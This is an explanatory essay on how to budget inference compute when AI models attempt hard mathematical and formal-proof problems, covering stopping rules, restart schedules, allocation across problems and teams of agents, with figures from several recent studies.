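Another attempt is worth making as long as the chance of a solution justifies the tokens it would use, and each failure should lower the estimate of that chance. Continuing one long attempt makes sense if attempts accumulate useful results, while starting a fresh one is better if they get stuck. If the budget has to cover many problems, little of it should go to those the model almost never solves, though these are hard to identify in advance.

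### What a solution costs on average

Suppose each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, and a checker recognises success. Let E be the average cost of reaching a solution. The first attempt costs c, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search is back where it began, so

E = c + (1 − p)E

which gives E = c/p. At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 1%, a solution costs $30,000 on average.

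Actual costs vary widely around this average. Half of searches succeed within 69 attempts, or $20,700, but one in twenty needs about 300 attempts, or $90,000, or more. A budget of $30,000 gives a 63% chance of getting a solution. If a person has to check each attempt, c should also include the cost of their time.

The formula applies to one problem at a time because, as with coverage, an average success rate across problems is misleading. If half the problems have p = 50% and the other half p = 1%, applying the formula to the average rate of 25.5% gives about four attempts per solution. But the easy problems need two attempts on average and the hard ones need 100, so the overall average is 51.

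### When to stop

A search should continue as long as

(chance of success in the next stretch) × (value of a solution) > cost of that stretch

If a solution is worth $20,000 and an attempt costs $300, another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success, p, is above 1.5%. If p were known, the hundredth attempt would be as good a bet as the first. In practice p is unknown, and every failure is evidence that it is low.

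Suppose one user thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or zero. By Bayes' rule, after n failures the probability that p is 10% has fallen to

0.9^n / (0.9^n + 1)

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a tenth of that. A second user also starts with a 5% chance for the first attempt, but spreads the possibilities for p smoothly between 0 and 1 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19). For this user, the chance after n failures is 1/(20 + n).

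| Failures so far | p is either 10% or zero | p could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The first user should stop after 17 failures and the second after 47. Both give the first attempt the same chance of success and see the same results, but the second user allows for problems that the model solves only rarely, so a run of failures lowers that user's estimate less.

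The chance of success can also rise as a single long attempt progresses. GPT-6 Astra's four solutions to Erdős problem 126 each cost between $150 and $250. Someone who looked only $50 ahead would have seen no chance of success and stopped immediately, so the stretch of spending being considered has to be long enough to complete a plausible proof. Estimating how long the problem would take a person may help with a first guess at that length, since AISI found that token needs rose with human working time on software and hacking tasks.

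*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a search can spend on problems it never solves. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and solved ten, at an estimated total cost of $1,760.

| Problems | Number | Approximate tokens | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
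| Easy | 4 | 100 million | 25 million |
| Medium | 4 | 400 million | 100 million |
| Hard | 2 | 600 million | 300 million |
| Unsolved | 2 | 800 million | 400 million |

These counts include input, and 95% of the tokens were earlier text that the model reread at a discounted price. Output made up less than 1% of the tokens but 23% of the cost, so a limit in dollars would be more meaningful here than a limit on total tokens.

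Many of the subagents working on the hardest problems failed at the same point without trying anything fundamentally new. Baudart and colleagues suggest stopping early when this happens. However, one of those problems, B5, was solved 46 hours into the run (including long pauses), after more than 80 subagents had worked on it, and a strict stopping rule might have prevented that. When many agents fail for the same reason, this is evidence that one approach is stuck, but it is little evidence about other approaches. It may therefore be better to make the agents try a different approach before giving up on the problem.

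### Restart or continue?

Computer scientists studied this choice long before language models existed. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, considered searches that always give a right answer when they finish but take a random amount of time. Let T be the number of tokens an attempt would need, and suppose the user abandons any attempt that reaches a limit t. The average cost per solution is then

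E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t)

This is c/p again, but now both c and p depend on the limit. If the distribution of T is known, the best strategy is to use the same limit on every attempt, the one that minimises this ratio.

In general, restarting an attempt helps if it becomes less likely to finish soon the longer it has run, and continuing helps if it becomes more likely. For example, suppose half of all attempts finish after 100,000 tokens, while the other half get stuck and need ten million. Letting every attempt run to the end uses 5.05 million tokens on average. Restarting any attempt that hasn't finished after 100,000 tokens uses 200,000 on average, about 25 times fewer. But if every attempt needs at least a million tokens, restarting after 500,000 will never produce a solution.

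On Erdős problem 74, which Astra disproved in all six attempts, restarting early would have cost more per solution. Only two of the disproofs cost less than $100. The published figures imply that stopping each attempt at $100 would have cost roughly $250 to $270 per solution, including failures. Letting every attempt finish cost between $130 and $180 per solution. The difference is large, though the sample is only six attempts.

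If nothing is known about T, Luby and colleagues recommend runs of the following lengths, in any convenient unit:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After two runs of any length, the schedule adds one twice as long. The first 15 runs spend eight units on each of the four lengths, so the budget is not concentrated on one guess at the right length. With a unit of 100,000 tokens, an attempt that needs 400,000 can first finish in the seventh run, which ends after 1.2 million tokens in total. Luby and colleagues proved that the schedule's average running time exceeds that of the best fixed limit by at most a logarithmic factor, and that no other schedule can guarantee much better. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies how to choose one schedule for a whole set of problems.

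Recent tests on AI agents suggest that it can be wasteful to put a whole budget into one long session or to split it into many fresh attempts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes tightly, where a program scores every submission. They compared long sessions with repeated fresh attempts using Elo ratings, which come from chess. The best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), because each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all. This is an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points, so making ten times as many fresh attempts always gains 400 points.

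Continuing a session gained more than this at first, but by 100 million tokens, input and output combined, every agent was gaining less. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents commit to one approach early in a session and then mostly refine it.

One study divided 100 million tokens among different numbers of sessions on a packing task. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, so three would produce the better packing about 82% of the time against one and 89% against ten. The prediction of three sessions came from the finding that the agent's gains fell below the 400-point rate at 38 million tokens. But 100 divided by 38 is 2.6, and the study's rule rounds down, so the prediction should have been two. The 38-million-token point was also measured on the same task, and results from similar tasks did not predict it well, so a user with a new problem would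 have to guess it.

For proofs in a formal language, the evidence favours spending tokens on refining an existing attempt rather than starting a new one. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that repeated refinement did much better than independent attempts on the 2025 Putnam problems under the same search settings, probably because a fresh start discards the lemmas already proved.

A system can also restart part of a proof and keep the rest. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes one that splits a proof into sections and records which depend on which. If a reviewer rejects a section, the system retries it using the failed version and the review, and keeps the finished work in other sections. This saves many tokens if the overall plan is sound, but a wrong plan may make the finished sections useless.

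### Dividing a budget among many problems

The next attempt at a problem matters only if all the earlier ones failed. After k attempts, one more therefore adds

p(1 − p)^k

to the expected number of solutions. This is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so a tenth attempt is most valuable on a problem with a 10% success rate and a hundredth on one with a 1% rate. On a problem with a success rate of one in 10,000, no attempt is worth much.

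The table divides 30 attempts among three invented problems with success rates of 50%, 5% and 0.01%.

| Method | Attempts at each problem | Problems solved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10, 10, 10 | 1.40 |
| More for harder problems | 2, 8, 20 | 1.09 |
| Best fixed shares | 6, 24, 0 | 1.69 |
| Taking turns, dropping solved problems | varies | 1.51 |
| Known success rates, dropping solved problems | varies | 1.76 |

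Giving the hardest problem the most attempts does worst here, but it is common. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found that at least 13 of 221 papers on dividing inference compute recommend it. Bae tested several rules for dividing compute on stored attempts, many of them from the Large Language Monkeys experiment, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. The best rule achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal shares where the model solved most problems, but at most 13% on hard sets, even when given the true success rates.

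With a reliable verifier, the simplest improvement is to stop working on a problem once it is solved. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) does this through successive elimination. Each round generates several new answers to every remaining problem, then removes those with a convincing answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) also shows the model problems it has already solved as examples, and reports higher coverage with fewer tokens.

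To do better than taking turns, a user needs to know which unsolved problems the model is likely to solve. Bae estimated this from a related model's past results. Bae used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each problem, draws one rate at random from each range, and attempts the problem with the highest draw. Each failure shifts that problem's range downwards. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27% with the same number of attempts.

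Information that was easier to get helped much less. When Gemini and Claude rated the difficulty of each problem from its text, the gain for the Pythia models was at most 1.7 percentage points. Their ratings matched difficulty for strong models better than difficulty for weak ones. On easier problems, using a related model's results with Thompson sampling could lower the share solved by up to 4.2 points. The verifier also has to be strict, because accepting 5% of wrong answers removed almost all of the benefit on hard sets.

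All the models in these tests were far weaker than current ones. The method may also work poorly on open problems. Four of the first five models that Epoch AI tested on its Erdős problems solved none of them, so their results are almost no help in choosing which problems a new model should try first.

Another option is to spend a small part of the budget on every problem and use the results to divide the rest, as Li and colleagues propose. This works when even failed attempts receive informative ratings. If a checker only accepts or rejects proofs, a few failures don't show whether a problem is hard or impossible.

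A model can also learn to adjust the length of its reasoning to each problem. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trained a model to choose between no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. The trained model used 76% fewer tokens than the original on GSM8K but only 12% fewer on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning. The savings therefore come mainly from easy problems, so anyone setting a budget for hard mathematics should not rely on them.

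### Teams of agents at equal compute

Agents that share their findings can build on one another's lemmas and avoid known dead ends, but they use tokens on messages and may all adopt the same bad idea. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organizing 100 agents that each ran for 12 hours. The agents ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and members of a team shared a forum. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested such a team.

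The one mathematical task, Carleson Formalization, showed the largest gain. The best team scored 54.8 out of 100, and the best independent agent scored 19.0. To explain such results, Wang and colleagues use the approximation

expected best score = μ + σ × a_N

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 independent agents, this gives 3.5 + 4.5 × 2.51 ≈ 15. For ten teams, it gives 23.2 + 15.7 × 1.54 ≈ 47. The teams lose little by having fewer chances, because a_N grows slowly, and they gain a lot from a higher average. A single team of 100 has only one chance, and on all four tasks the average score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

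This comparison equalises agent-hours, not tokens. Each task also had only 10 or 11 team runs, so 54.8 is essentially the best result of one small batch.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A team of five communicating agents solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, but used nearly twice as many output tokens. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. Communication therefore had a large advantage at equal compute, though the team solved only four of the 25 games even once. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents did better because the team had not yet gained enough from communicating to make up for the tokens used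 on coordination. On command-line tasks, where agents couldn't reliably measure their progress, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

The benefits of discussion between agents are much less clear on questions with no verifier. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies, most of them sceptical of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a group of agents had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also give several answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, on questions that require combining several facts, one agent matched or beat groups with the same number of reasoning tokens.

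Two direct comparisons on MMLU-Pro disagree about whether debate and mixture-of-agents beat majority voting. In debate, agents revise their answers after reading each other's, while in mixture-of-agents, a model combines several drafts. With Llama 3.1 70B and similar compute, Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points and mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7. With the 8-billion-parameter version, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate was 1.5 points worse than voting at equal tokens, a difference that could be due to chance, and mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points worse. The larger model may be better at using other agents' answers. Wunderlich and colleagues also reported the best of many settings for each method, which may favour methods with more settings to adjust.

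Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that agents that all see the same question cannot give each other new information about it. They can still share the results of computation, and in formal mathematics Lean can confirm that a shared lemma is correct before other agents build on it. This probably makes proof search better suited to teamwork than multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents exchanged millions of messages, but nobody has published a comparable run without such messages.

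How a team is organised also matters. Wang and colleagues found that teams with one agent assigning the work did worse than independent agents on all three tasks reported, partly because the other agents had to wait for instructions. *Prove2Me* (2026) warns that agents with no coordination may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, and proposes that a person or agent leading the project fix the exact statements of the main lemmas in advance.

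One compromise is to delay sharing among agents. The prompt in *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper about an optimisation method, coordinates up to 64 agents. It keeps most of them unaware of the favoured approach in the early rounds and lets them exchange ideas only after each has developed its own. Delaying sharing addresses the tendency of large teams to converge too soon, but the paper's success doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives.

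Parallel work can also be worth the extra tokens when time is short. *FormaTheoria* (2026) compared two ways of proving Glauberman's Z* theorem, a result about finite groups, in Lean. Working on one part at a time took 51.4 hours, while running up to ten agents at once on independent parts took 12.3 hours and used 45.7% more tokens.
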